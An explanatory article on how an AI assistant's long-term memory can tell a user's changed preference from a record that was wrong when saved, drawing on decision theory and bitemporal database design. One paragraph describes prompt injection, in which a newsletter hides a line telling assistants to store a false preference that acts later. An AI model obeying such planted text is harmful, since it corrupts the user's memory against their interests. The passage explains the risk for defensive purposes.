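# Telling a user's change of preference from an earlier mistake in an assistant's long-term memory

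## How an assistant comes to hold a record that no longer fits the user

An AI assistant's long-term memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. The language model in an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini composes each reply from the text in its input, and a new conversation starts without the text of the old one. Developers therefore add a store outside the model. Software saves short statements about the user there and later copies some of them into the model's input, so a person who mentioned a nut allergy in spring doesn't have to mention it again in autumn. OpenAI released its first memory feature for ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of its rebuilt memory system, the feature now has to work for hundreds of millions of users and over several years.

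Over several years, people change and mistakes accumulate in an assistant's memory. Eventually a user will say something that contradicts an entry, either because the user has changed or because the entry was wrong when the assistant wrote it. In both cases the assistant should use the new information from now on, but if the entry was wrong, it should also correct anything it based on that entry.

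### Mara and the lamb

Suppose that on 4 March a user named Mara asks her assistant for vegetarian recipes for a dinner. The assistant supplies them and stores "Mara is vegetarian". On 20 June she asks for help with a party, and the assistant plans a menu without meat because of that entry. On 15 September she tells it, "order me the lamb".

A *record* is an entry in the assistant's memory that states something about the user, such as "Mara is vegetarian." A *preference change* has occurred if the record was true when the assistant made it but the user's preference has since become different. A *record error* is a record that was false when the assistant made it, whatever the user prefers later. If Mara ate meat in March, gave it up for May and June, and then went back to it, the record would have happened to match her diet for two months. It would still be a record error, because it was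 false when the assistant made it on 4 March.

The difference shows in the June menu. If Mara was a vegetarian in spring and took up meat again in August, the menu was right for the party and nobody needs to revisit it. If she ate meat all along and only wanted something to cook for a vegetarian friend in March, the menu was a mistake. Other conclusions may be mistakes as well: a line in her profile about plant-based cooking, a list of restaurants, a standing grocery order. The assistant would have to find and repair these, whereas after a change it mostly has to stop relying on them. (Had she changed in May, the menu would have been wrong although the record was once true, which is why a memory needs to store when a preference held as well as when the assistant recorded it.)

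"Order me the lamb" doesn't settle which of these happened. It is evidence about September, but the two explanations differ about March. Mara would say the same thing whether she stopped being a vegetarian in August or had never been one. An assistant that follows her newest statement will get her dinner right in both cases, but it will learn nothing more about the party.

### From a conversation to a record

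Following the March conversation through the system helps show why both explanations are possible. Designs vary, but *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for locating failures in memory systems, reduces them to three operations: summarization, storage and retrieval.

The process starts with the saved conversation, H. On 4 March, H is everything Mara and the assistant wrote about the dinner. Summarization turns H into a shorter text, H′, which should contain whatever is worth keeping. In this step, a request for recipes becomes a sentence about Mara. Of the four systems tested, Mem0 has a language model extract single facts, while A-MEM writes descriptive notes.

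Storage then uses H′ and the existing memory M to produce an updated memory M′. The system may add an entry, merge it with a similar one, overwrite something older, or do nothing. In Mem0, a language model chooses whether to add, update or delete. ChatGPT does much of this in the background, through a process OpenAI calls "dreaming", which reviews many past chats and rewrites the overall description of the user. Claude saves separate topics while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

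The background method saves facts that the user never asked the assistant to remember. ChatGPT's original saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an explicit "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Not needing such cues spares users effort, but it also makes the stored memories depend more on how the system interprets a conversation and less on what users chose to save.

When Mara returns on 20 June with a question Q, the system retrieves a set of records R for the model. The usual method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system returns the k records whose numbers are closest to those of the question. "Mara is vegetarian" is close to a question about a party menu, so the system retrieves it and the model plans accordingly. The system may never retrieve the March conversation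 itself, which can leave the assistant working from only those three words.

Those three words can have a large effect on what the assistant does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval. A stored preference can also silently set the defaults when the assistant uses a tool. If Mara's assistant buys groceries for her, the record may affect what it buys without ever appearing in a reply where she could object to it.

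### Where a false record gets in

In Mara's case, summarization is the suspect step, because she spoke about a dinner and the record is about her. The assistant may have over-generalized, turning a wish for one evening into a lasting trait. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something a user might save. That is a standing instruction in the user's own words, and it makes no claim about what the user eats. Mara gave no standing instruction and made no claim about herself, so both came from the assistant.

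Garg and colleagues built a test for a closely related loss. Each item hides a conditional rule in a short essay, for instance that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The system must then say whether Sylas, who has just been meditating, would draw one now. A system that kept only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will answer yes. In a harder version, the rule is split across three sentences that aren't next to each other. Mara's "for a dinner" is the same kind of condition, and probably easier to lose because she never said "only".

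Some false records arise when an assistant attributes one person's wishes to another. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google white paper on the Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other Google data, lists this among the feature's known faults. For example, Gemini may find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and start suggesting concerts, when the user bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The same confusion can arise when a household shares an account. If the vegetarian in the story was Mara's dinner guest, her record came from this kind of mistake.

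The receipt also shows a weakness of inferring preferences from behaviour. Venkatachary writes that Gemini often treats a transaction as a completed action, so it may recommend the second book in a series to someone who returned the first one the next day. Gemini may also misread information, mistaking a mother for a grandmother in an ambiguous email or treating a future deadline as past.

An assistant can damage its memory even when the new statement is accurate. Garg and colleagues describe systems that treat compatible facts as contradictions. These systems refuse to store "Dan likes burgers" because the memory already contains "Dan likes pizza", or overwrite the older of two preferences that could both be true. Suppose Mara's memory had contained "Mara loves slow-cooked lamb" since January. A system that saw a conflict in March might have deleted the January record, which was the best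 evidence that the new record was false. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a general framework for how agents learn through memory, also warns that removing duplicates and resolving conflicts may overwrite earlier records or change whether they still count as valid evidence. Keeping every record causes problems too. According to an OpenAI statement in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, ChatGPT's older saved memories could contradict one another, and users had to keep them up to date.

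Garg and colleagues found that putting a stronger model inside the memory systems, or retrieving more records per question, barely improved results and in several cases made them worse. The systems also failed on different tasks. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of linked items, did well on causal reasoning but very poorly when it had to recall several coexisting preferences, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. These were four research systems, and the commercial products may behave differently, but even a more capable model can't recover a condition that the store no longer contains.

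Finally, someone other than the user can plant a false record. An assistant that reads email or web pages on the user's behalf may come across text containing an attacker's instructions to it (engineers call this prompt injection). A newsletter from a maker of meat substitutes could include a hidden line telling assistants to remember the reader as a vegetarian. Ding and colleagues stress that an entry planted in one ordinary interaction can take effect much later, after the attacker has gone, and that filtering the current conversation won't catch it because it is already stored. Venkatachary reports that Google has worked on making its feature more resistant to such injections, though that doesn't rule them out.

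A record that was true when it was saved can also stop fitting because time passes and nobody tells the assistant what has changed. For example, Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has since divorced. OpenAI's background process handles one version of the problem by rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The software can use the trip's date to work out that it has ended, but "Mara is vegetarian" has no end date, so the record looks the same in September whether she has changed, was never a vegetarian, or still is one.

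### What a user can see and correct

By late 2026 all three assistants let users view and correct the assistant's memory. In ChatGPT, Mara would open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary in which she can highlight a passage and correct it, or type a correction into a text field; she can also tell ChatGPT the correction in a chat. For some replies, a "Sources" button shows which past chat or saved memory contributed, which could lead her back to the March conversation. The summary may omit details, so ChatGPT may still use a record that doesn't appear there.

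Deleting information takes more work because a saved memory is separate from the chat it came from, and deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory. OpenAI advises users to delete both and to remove the information from files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and doesn't delete the source.

Claude keeps its entries under Topics in the memory settings, where the user can read, edit or delete each one, or ask for a change in the chat. These entries, too, remain after the conversation they came from is deleted. In the older version, which Anthropic still describes for Enterprise plans, deleting a conversation also removed its content from memory. By default Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religious beliefs, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy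 as an example of what a user has to opt in to. Health and religion are common reasons for a diet, so it seems possible for a memory to record what someone eats but not why. The reason would be useful later for judging whether the diet is likely to have changed.

Gemini gained a comparable page in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page sorts remembered details into categories such as relationships, work and preferences, and that users can edit them, remove them or check the history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. To remove a detail that Gemini took from a connected app such as Gmail, a user has to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app, because either source alone may bring it back,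 according to an earlier Google help page. Corrections don't always work, either. Venkatachary's list of faults includes a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

These controls make it fairly easy to change what the assistant will do next, but they do much less to establish what was true before. OpenAI tells users they can report remembered information as "incorrect or outdated", and offers the same route for both. Anthropic's example of a fix is to "correct your company's old name", although the old name was presumably right until the company changed it. The change history in Gemini, and the version history that some ChatGPT users have for saved memories, can help a user trace an edit, but the date of an edit doesn't show when a preference changed. If Mara replaces her entry with "Mara eats meat" on 15 September, the assistant will get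 her next dinner right, but the new entry won't record whether she was a vegetarian in March.

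## The kinds of difference between an old record and a new statement

Whether "Mara is vegetarian" was true in March depends on what kind of fact it states. She might have disliked meat, objected to killing animals, or avoided meat because of her cholesterol, and each reason could end in a different way. In some versions of the story, the lamb in September involves neither a change of preference nor an earlier mistake. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what a preference is and whether people's basic preferences ever change, and their distinctions help sort these cases.

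### What would make the record true

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats two relations as basic, strictly preferring A to B and being indifferent between them. "Mara is vegetarian" implies many such comparisons, for example that she would rather eat the risotto than the lamb and the falafel than the burger. "Order me the lamb" reveals at most one, between the lamb and whatever else the restaurant had on 15 September. If the only other main course was a goat's cheese tart and Mara can't stand goat's cheese, the assistant has learned very little about her other preferences.

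The alternatives also need a full description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a preference for coffee over tea is always about a particular use, such as a customer drinking it or a merchant stocking it. Likewise, Mara was choosing dishes to serve in her March conversation, which is a different comparison from choosing dishes to eat.

There are two main views of what makes it true that someone prefers one thing to another. The first is that a preference is a state of mind, which combines with beliefs to produce choices. The second, long the usual view in economics, is that statements about preferences only summarize choices. On this view, Mara strictly prefers risotto to lamb if she never takes the lamb when she could have the risotto.

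The two views disagree about when a record is false. Suppose Mara spent the winter with a vegetarian sister, ate what her sister cooked, and longed for a steak the whole time. If a preference is a state of mind, "Mara prefers vegetarian food" was false in March, even though every receipt was consistent with it. If a preference is a summary of choices, whether the record was true depends on what she could have chosen. If she passed up steaks she could easily have bought, it was true despite her longing. If she never had the opportunity, there were no choices to summarize, and the record was neither true nor false.

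The choice view also has difficulty with exceptions. If a strict preference for vegetarian food means never choosing meat over it, a single order of lamb refutes Mara's preference, unless the observer divides her life into periods and starts a new one in September. Her choices up to that evening don't show whether a new period has begun or she made an exception. On the mental view, she can still prefer vegetarian food and eat lamb once, perhaps to please a host.

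The mental view suits an assistant better. An assistant has to guess what Mara will want in situations that are new to her, so it needs some explanation of her choices, which a summary of them can't provide. The drawback is that all the assistant's evidence is indirect. Her purchases show what she did, and her account of what she wanted in March relies on a memory that may be faulty.

### New information, same tastes

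Sometimes a person's choice reverses although nothing they ultimately care about has changed. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory shows how. It separates the acts a person can choose, the states the world might be in, and the consequences of each act in each state. The person assigns a numerical utility to each consequence and a probability to each state. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

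Suppose that what Mara minds is how farms treat animals. Her acts are ordering the lamb and ordering the risotto. The possible states are that the lamb comes from a good farm or from a bad one. She gives lamb from a good farm a utility of 10, lamb from a bad farm −20, and the risotto 4 in either case. In March she puts the chance of a good farm at 20%:

- lamb: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14
- risotto: 4

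In September the menu names the supplier, and it's a farm she has visited. Her probability rises to 90%:

- lamb: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- risotto: 4

She now orders the lamb, as she would at any probability above 80%, and none of her utilities has changed. Her preference between the dishes is *derived*, because it depends on her beliefs and on something else she wants. Her preference between the consequences is *fundamental* if it doesn't depend on any further preference.

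In this story, "Mara prefers vegetarian dishes to lamb" was true in March but isn't true of this lamb, so it is a preference change. "Mara objects to eating animals" would have been a record error from the start. The same order can therefore show that a record is out of date, if the assistant recorded what she picks, or that it was never true, if the assistant recorded why she picks it. Her reason also affects how widely the assistant should apply the change. Her new information concerns lamb from one farm, so the assistant shouldn't start suggesting cheap burgers.

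A derived preference can become fundamental without any visible sign. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of people who stop eating meat for their health, miss bacon at first, and gradually lose the taste for it. Their shopping looks the same throughout. If a doctor told them in the first month that bacon had never been a risk, they would probably go back to it, but if they heard this in the third year, they might well still refuse it.

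Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does without Savage's three categories. Everything in it is a proposition, such as "I order the lamb" or "the farm treats its animals well", and every proposition has a desirability. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, explains desirability as news value, or how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. It is an average over the ways the proposition could come true:

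v(lamb) = v(lamb and good farm) × p(good farm | lamb) + v(lamb and bad farm) × p(bad farm | lamb)

Here v is desirability, and p(good farm | lamb) is the probability of a good farm given that Mara orders the lamb. Her numbers lead to the same choices as before. Jeffrey's framework can also express her wish that farms treat animals well whether or not she eats there, which Savage's can't because it doesn't include preferences about states. But Jeffrey's framework has no built-in distinction between what she wants for its own sake and what she wants for the sake of something else. Much of what users tell an assistant also lacks this distinction, such as "I don't want lamb", which leaves the reason open.

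### Whether tastes ever change

If information can reverse a choice, perhaps it explains every apparent change of taste. Stigler and Becker (1977) defend a position close to this in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and looking for changes in prices, incomes, skills or information whenever behaviour changes. They argue that "her tastes changed" ends an inquiry, while assuming stable tastes keeps it going and often turns up something that can be checked. They don't try to prove that tastes are stable.

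Stigler and Becker are most convincing on cases that seem to count against them. People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, as if their taste for it had grown. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that listeners want music appreciation, M, and produce it themselves from listening time t and skill S, so that M = M(t, S). Past listening adds to skill, so an experienced listener needs less time to produce the same appreciation and chooses more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect in their account. Taking it for euphoria today reduces a person's capacity for euphoria later, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin, and a person who won't accept much less euphoria uses more and more. They treat advertising as changing what buyers believe a product will do for them. Habit also fits their account, since making a new decision takes time and information, and carrying on as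 before can take less of both.

Mara may have ordered vegetarian dishes in spring because the restaurant near her old office did them well, and then changed jobs. If habits save effort, she may also have kept ordering them for months after that reason no longer applied. The date she first ordered lamb would then be a poor guide to when anything changed.

One argument for fundamental change is that heroin, growing up and pregnancy all act on the brain. If preferences depend on the brain, it would be surprising if none of these ever altered a basic one. Some changes are also hard to explain by new information. Cadilhac and colleagues describe someone who prefers fish to soup, tastes a soup with turmeric, which she had never heard of, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. As Dietrich and List (2010) explain in *Where do preferences come from?!*, a person who only updates on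 information must already have given some probability to every outcome that turns out to matter, and she can't have done so for an ingredient she had never heard of. They also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he's inside. If only his information could change, he would have no reason to guard against his own later choice.

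*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) describes three models. In the first, only the person's information changes; in the second, prior beliefs may change as well; in the third, so may fundamental desires. Stigler and Becker need one of the first two models to be enough to explain changes in preference. They could probably stretch their theory to cover the lost taste for bacon by treating the enjoyment of bacon as a skill that fades without practice. But a theory that can always add another hidden skill is hard to test, and the added skill may be no better supported than the change of taste it replaces. A change in fundamental desires seems the more natural explanation in at least some cases.

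Their advice still applies to an assistant, which should look for a new fact, price or circumstance before recording a change of taste. The difference between change and error doesn't depend on who is right. Even if fundamental tastes never change, the assistant either recorded Mara's March preference between lamb and risotto correctly or it didn't.

### Three models of what changes

When a user changes one preference, others may have to change with it, and an assistant with many records about food needs some idea of which ones. Three models differ on which preferences those are.

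Bradley's *preference kinematics* extends the Bayesian rule for updating beliefs to desires. It starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. Experience changes their probabilities or desirabilities, and the person's new preferences follow from those changes as long as conditional preferences (what the person wants on the supposition that one of the possibilities is true) stay fixed. In Bradley's example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if there is fish and red if there is meat. The guest phones the hosts to find out the menu and then prefers the wine that goes with it. If the menu is fish and an assistant has stored "prefers red wine", the guest's new preference will seem to contradict the record, even though the guest has only learned what is for dinner.

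Bradley's 2007 paper confines itself to changes that come from beliefs, but the same rule can handle a change of taste. If only desirabilities move, the new desirability v* of any prospect X is

v*(X) = v(X) + Σ (v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ | X)

where the Aᵢ are the possibilities. Say that eating meat becomes 6 points more desirable to Mara and eating without meat stays where it was. A grill restaurant where she would eat meat with probability 0.9 gains 5.4 points, and a picnic where the probability is 0.2 gains 1.2. The change spreads to other plans in proportion to how likely they are to involve meat.

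The rule has a limit. As Bradley notes, someone who learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking may come away with attitudes that the facts alone wouldn't have produced, and then the conditional preferences don't stay fixed. Similarly, Mara gains information if she reads that the lamb is good, but if she tries some and loves it, more than her beliefs may have changed.

Sven Ove Hansson's model represents preferences as comparisons instead of numbers. It adapts a theory of belief change called AGM, after its three authors' initials. *Revision* means the person adopts a new comparison, such as lamb over risotto, and *contraction* means she gives one up without adopting its opposite. Revision in this sense is a change in Mara's preferences and doesn't imply that anyone had been mistaken about them. Two other operations add or remove an alternative. After a revision, the person changes her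 other preferences only as much as needed to make them consistent again.

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares the two models on a small example. A woman prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't keep all her old preferences, and three strict orders would accommodate the new one:

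- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

The first two each reverse two of her three original comparisons, and the last reverses all three. Hansson's model therefore rules out the last but doesn't separate the first two. Bradley's model doesn't rule out any of them, because it needs new desirabilities for all three cuisines as inputs, and the woman is trying to work out how to assign those.

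Grüne-Yanoff therefore makes four criticisms of the Bayesian model. First, it is unrealistic, because a change often begins with a single comparison. Someone choosing from 23 items at her favourite lunch place may notice that two of them have swapped places in her ranking. Second, the model doesn't describe how that reversal affects the other items. Third, it ignores information she already has about how close each possible new ordering is to the old one and which comparisons she has never made. Fourth, adding a measure of closeness to the model can make its advice worse. One measure counts how many options get a new score. If the favourite of four dishes drops to last place, only one score has changed, so the measure treats this as a minimal change even though three comparisons have reversed. Another measure adds up the sizes of the changes in score, and it treats all three orders in the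 restaurant example as equally close to the original.

The criticisms depend on a principle of conservatism, that people shouldn't change preferences without need. Grüne-Yanoff defends it by arguing that changing preferences takes effort, that long-term plans depend on stable preferences, and that an old preference may rest on reasoning the person has since forgotten. He also grants that minimal change can be wrong. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, ceasing to like one may be a good reason to stop liking the other, and Hansson's model can't easily represent that. It also lacks the degrees of belief and desire that Bradley's model handles well. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* brings the two traditions closer by showing that, under certain conditions, minimal changes in preferences yield the standard Bayesian rule for updating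 beliefs.

The criticisms about single comparisons matter for an assistant because users rarely supply more than one. Someone who says "I'd rather have Chinese than Afghan these days" hasn't said where Bangladeshi now ranks. The assistant has grounds to change the comparison between Chinese and Afghan, and to be less sure of the two that involve Bangladeshi.

Dietrich and List take a third approach, in which preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives. At any moment only some properties matter to the person, and these form her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers x to y when x's properties in M rank above y's. The weighing relation stays the same while M varies.

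Dietrich and List give the example of choosing between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation ranks cakes with both properties first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. When both properties matter to her, the person prefers a healthy, unsweetened cake to a sweet, unhealthy one, but when only sweetness matters, she prefers the sweet one. Dietrich and List also mention someone who used to care whether food was rich but, after suffering from gallstones, now judges it by whether it is healthy.

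In Dietrich and List's model, the situation can determine which properties matter to a person, so a preference may reverse and later reverse back. Mara may choose food by what everyone at the table can eat when she cooks for guests, and by taste when she eats out alone. Her way of choosing in each situation could have stayed the same for years. The model makes testable predictions only if one specifies which situations bring out which properties, so a stored preference is of little use to an assistant without the situation it came from. The model doesn't cover someone who comes to rank taste above health when both matter to her, because she has changed her weighing relation, which Dietrich and List hold fixed.

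### When there was no earlier preference

Mara may not have had a preference between lamb and vegetarian food in March, though we have assumed so far that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in everyday life people neither have nor need a complete ranking of their options, although decision theorists often assume that a person can rank any two. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four.

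A preference that a user forms for the first time is neither a change nor a correction, because it doesn't replace an earlier preference or show that she wanted the same thing all along. If the memory held nothing on the subject, the assistant can add the new preference. If the memory already contained a claim that she had a preference, that claim was false when the assistant made it, but the assistant has no opposite preference to record for that earlier time.

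Whether someone has compared two options also affects how much has to change later. Grüne-Yanoff imagines two people who both prefer A to B and B to C. Only the second has compared A with C, and that person prefers A. Both then come to prefer C to B, and after that B to A. The first person can adopt the new preferences without giving up any others. The second has three preferences that form a circle (C over B, B over A, A over C) and must give one up. An assistant that scores every option with a number treats everyone like the second person, since any two numbers can be compared. It may then detect a contradiction in preferences that it filled in itself.

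In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet gave a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people picked the safer bet when they had to choose, but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. It is hard to say which bet they preferred, because the answer changed with the question. Slovic, Lichtenstein and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. They build these *constructed preferences* from whatever the question brings to mind, such as the size of the prize when the question is about a price.

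If that were true of everything an assistant stores, there might never be an earlier preference for a record to match, and "false when made" would lose much of its meaning. The objection is serious for some records. A user who has never thought about hotels might pick a quiet one over a central one because the assistant listed noise first. That user may not have had a preference about hotels, in which case a different answer later would be neither a change of preference nor a correction of a mistake.

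But the objection doesn't apply to every record. Assistants also store facts, such as whether Mara ate meat in March or whether a user has an allergy, and these don't depend on how anyone asks about them. Many preferences are also old and well practised. Someone who has refused meat for twenty years is unlikely to make up her answer when a waiter asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of incomplete preferences helps with the cases in between. Sometimes a person would reach the same answer by any sensible route if she thought about it, so a record of that answer can be right or wrong even if she has never put it into words. Sometimes she could sensibly reach several different answers, and then nothing about her settles the matter in advance.

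Even if Mara had no general preference about meat in March, she may have been disposed to choose a vegetarian menu whenever she thought about her guests. Dietrich and List suggest reading their weighing relation as this kind of disposition, meaning what the person would prefer if certain properties mattered to her. In that case, "Mara chooses vegetarian food for guests" would have been true, and "Mara is vegetarian" would have been false because it went beyond anything that was true of her. So the distinction between change and error still applies to records that keep to what the person did, said or was disposed to choose in a given situation, but we can't assume that every contradiction is one or the other.

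### Mara's lamb, case by case

Some explanations of the lamb don't require a theory of how preferences change. Mara may have told the assistant in March that she was vegetarian when she wasn't, because it was simpler than explaining her guest's diet. The assistant would have copied her words accurately, but the record would be false. She may eat vegetarian food at home and meat in restaurants, as she has for years, in which case the record was wrong only in its *scope*, the situations to which a preference applies. Or she may be a vegetarian who eats lamb once a year, on her grandmother's birthday. More than one explanation can be true, since the record may have been false in March and her preferences may also have changed afterward.

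In the table, "Mara is vegetarian" means that she prefers to eat vegetarian dishes rather than meat. In every row, she has just said "order me the lamb".

| Case | What was true in March | What is true now | The March record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record error | She liked meat and ate it; the recipes were for a guest. | The same. | False when made |
| Her own earlier misstatement | She liked meat and ate it, but said she was vegetarian. | The same, and she now says so. | False when made, though it matches her words |
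| New information | She preferred vegetarian dishes because she distrusted the farms. | She cares about the same things and prefers lamb from a farm she trusts. | True when made; no longer true of this lamb |
| Fundamental change | She preferred vegetarian dishes for their own sake. | She prefers meat, and no new fact accounts for it. | True when made; no longer true |
| Different scope | She preferred vegetarian food at home and meat in restaurants. | The same. | False as a general statement; true of meals at home |
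| One-off exception | She preferred vegetarian dishes. | She still does, apart from this one meal. | True when made and still true |
| Newly formed preference | She had no settled preference between the two. | She prefers lamb. | False when made, but with no opposite preference to replace it |

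## Storing when a preference held and when it was recorded

A memory that stores only one line about Mara's diet and the date of its last edit can't represent most of these cases. Business records have long had the same problem. A clerk who types a new salary into an employee's file may be entering a raise or fixing a typing error, and only if it was an error was the earlier pay wrong too. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to distinguish the two by storing two kinds of date with every entry.

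### Four kinds of table

*Valid time* is the period during which a fact is true, so a preference's valid time is the period during which the user has it. *Transaction time*, or system time, is the period during which the memory treats the record as correct. Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn set out the distinction in a 1985 taxonomy. Snodgrass and Christian Jensen later developed it into practical methods for managing data, and the SQL:2011 database language standard supports both kinds of time.

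People can enter any valid time, past or future, and revise it when they learn more. The computer's clock sets the transaction time, and nobody can revise it later, because what the memory contained on a past date is fixed.

A table can store when a preference held, when it was recorded, both, or neither. Suppose Mara says on 15 September that she stopped being vegetarian on 1 August. A *snapshot* table stores neither time, so "eats meat" overwrites "vegetarian".

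A *rollback* table stores transaction time only. It shows that the memory contained "vegetarian" from 4 March to 15 September and "eats meat" after that, which explains why the June menu had no meat. But it would contain the same rows if she had never been vegetarian. The change histories that Gemini and ChatGPT offer some users work roughly this way.

A *historical* table stores valid time only. It can show that she was vegetarian until 1 August, or that she ate meat all along. But correcting the table erases the mistaken record, so if she ate meat all along, the assistant can't tell that the June menu was based on a mistake. A *bitemporal* table stores both times and avoids both problems.

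| Kind of table | What does she eat now? | What did the memory contain on 20 June? | What did she eat on 20 June, as far as we know now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Yes | No | No |
| Rollback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Historical | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bitemporal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

("Yes" means that the table can answer the question.)

### Mara's rows

Each row of a bitemporal table has two intervals, which by convention are closed-open. The interval [4 March, 1 August) includes 4 March and every day through 31 July, but not 1 August, so the next interval can begin on 1 August without a gap or an overlap. The sign ∞ means that the interval has no known end. Until 15 September, Mara's table has a single row:

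| Row | Preference | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vegetarian | [4 March, ∞) | [4 March, ∞) |

If she says on 15 September that she stopped being vegetarian on 1 August, the transaction time of row A ends and two rows replace it:

| Row | Preference | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vegetarian | [4 March, ∞) | [4 March, 15 September) |
| B | Vegetarian | [4 March, 1 August) | [15 September, ∞) |
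| C | Eats meat | [1 August, ∞) | [15 September, ∞) |

Row B is necessary because simply changing row A's valid time to end on 1 August would make it look as if that end date had been recorded in March. Nobody could then explain why the assistant was still recommending lentils on 20 August.

If she says instead that the record was wrong, one row replaces row A:

| Row | Preference | Valid time | Transaction time |
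|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vegetarian | [4 March, ∞) | [4 March, 15 September) |
| D | Eats meat | [4 March, ∞) | [15 September, ∞) |

An *as-of query* takes two dates. It returns the rows whose valid time contains the first date and whose transaction time contains the second. Here are three such queries, with "now" standing for any day after 15 September:

| Her preference on | As known on | If she changed | If the record was wrong |
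|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 20 June | Vegetarian (A) | Vegetarian (A) |
| 20 June | now | Vegetarian (B) | Eats meat (D) |
| now | now | Eats meat (C) | Eats meat (D) |

Only the second query distinguishes a change of preference from an earlier mistake, because it shows whether the menu without meat suited her. The first query shows why the assistant planned that menu.

The first date in the query matters too. If Mara had changed her diet on 10 May, the second query would return "eats meat" even though the March record was true when the assistant made it. Checking whether a record was an error requires the date the assistant made it, while checking whether a menu was wrong requires the date of the party.

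### Dates that nobody knows

The table can express either verdict, but it doesn't help to reach one. The software will store whichever set of rows it receives.

Even users who know that a preference has changed rarely know when it changed. Mara may remember only that she started eating meat again "over the summer". If the assistant enters 15 September as the start date because that is when she mentioned it, the table will wrongly show that she wasn't eating meat in August.

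*Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a partly built design for personal agents, represents an unknown start or end with an open bound rather than a placeholder such as 31 December 9999. An open end means "still true as far as the system knows". That suits row A, since in March nobody knew when Mara's preference would end. It doesn't suit a preference that certainly ended sometime between June and August.

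In the 1990s, Curtis Dyreson and Snodgrass developed a method for such cases, which they called *valid-time indeterminacy*. In its simplest form, the table stores the earliest and latest possible dates for a boundary. Mara's vegetarian period would end between 1 June and 31 August. An as-of query then has three possible answers: she was vegetarian on 20 April, she wasn't on 10 September, and she may have been on 20 June.

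The table can also store probabilities. If she was equally likely to change on any of the 92 days from 1 June to 31 August, the probability that she was still vegetarian on 20 June is 72/92, or about 78%, because 72 of those days fall after 20 June. But equal likelihood is only a guess, and storing just the two dates doesn't require it. The dates already show that she may have been vegetarian on 20 June, which is enough to stop the assistant from calling the June menu right or wrong.

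The start of a preference is also often uncertain. The assistant learned of Mara's diet on 4 March, but if she really was vegetarian, she had probably been one for some time, so the accurate start for row A is "4 March or earlier". If the start were stored as exactly 4 March, a query about January would return nothing, and a poorly written program might treat that as evidence that she ate meat then.

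### Source, scope and status

Two time intervals don't cover every explanation listed for the lamb. Mara may eat vegetarian food at home and meat in restaurants, or the preference may have belonged to her guest. The memory also needs fields for provenance, scope and status.

A record's *provenance* is where it came from, which may be the user's own words, an inference by the assistant, or another source. If "Mara is vegetarian" links to the March conversation, the assistant can reread her request and see that she said "for a dinner" and never mentioned her own diet. Without the link, the assistant can't check how it reached that conclusion.

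The link works only if the conversation, or a dated note of it, still exists. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on artificial users whose true histories were known in advance. None of the language models that wrote memories created dated entries for individual events on its own. When ordinary software created a dated entry for each event, the systems went from systematically failing questions about the past to answering them almost perfectly.

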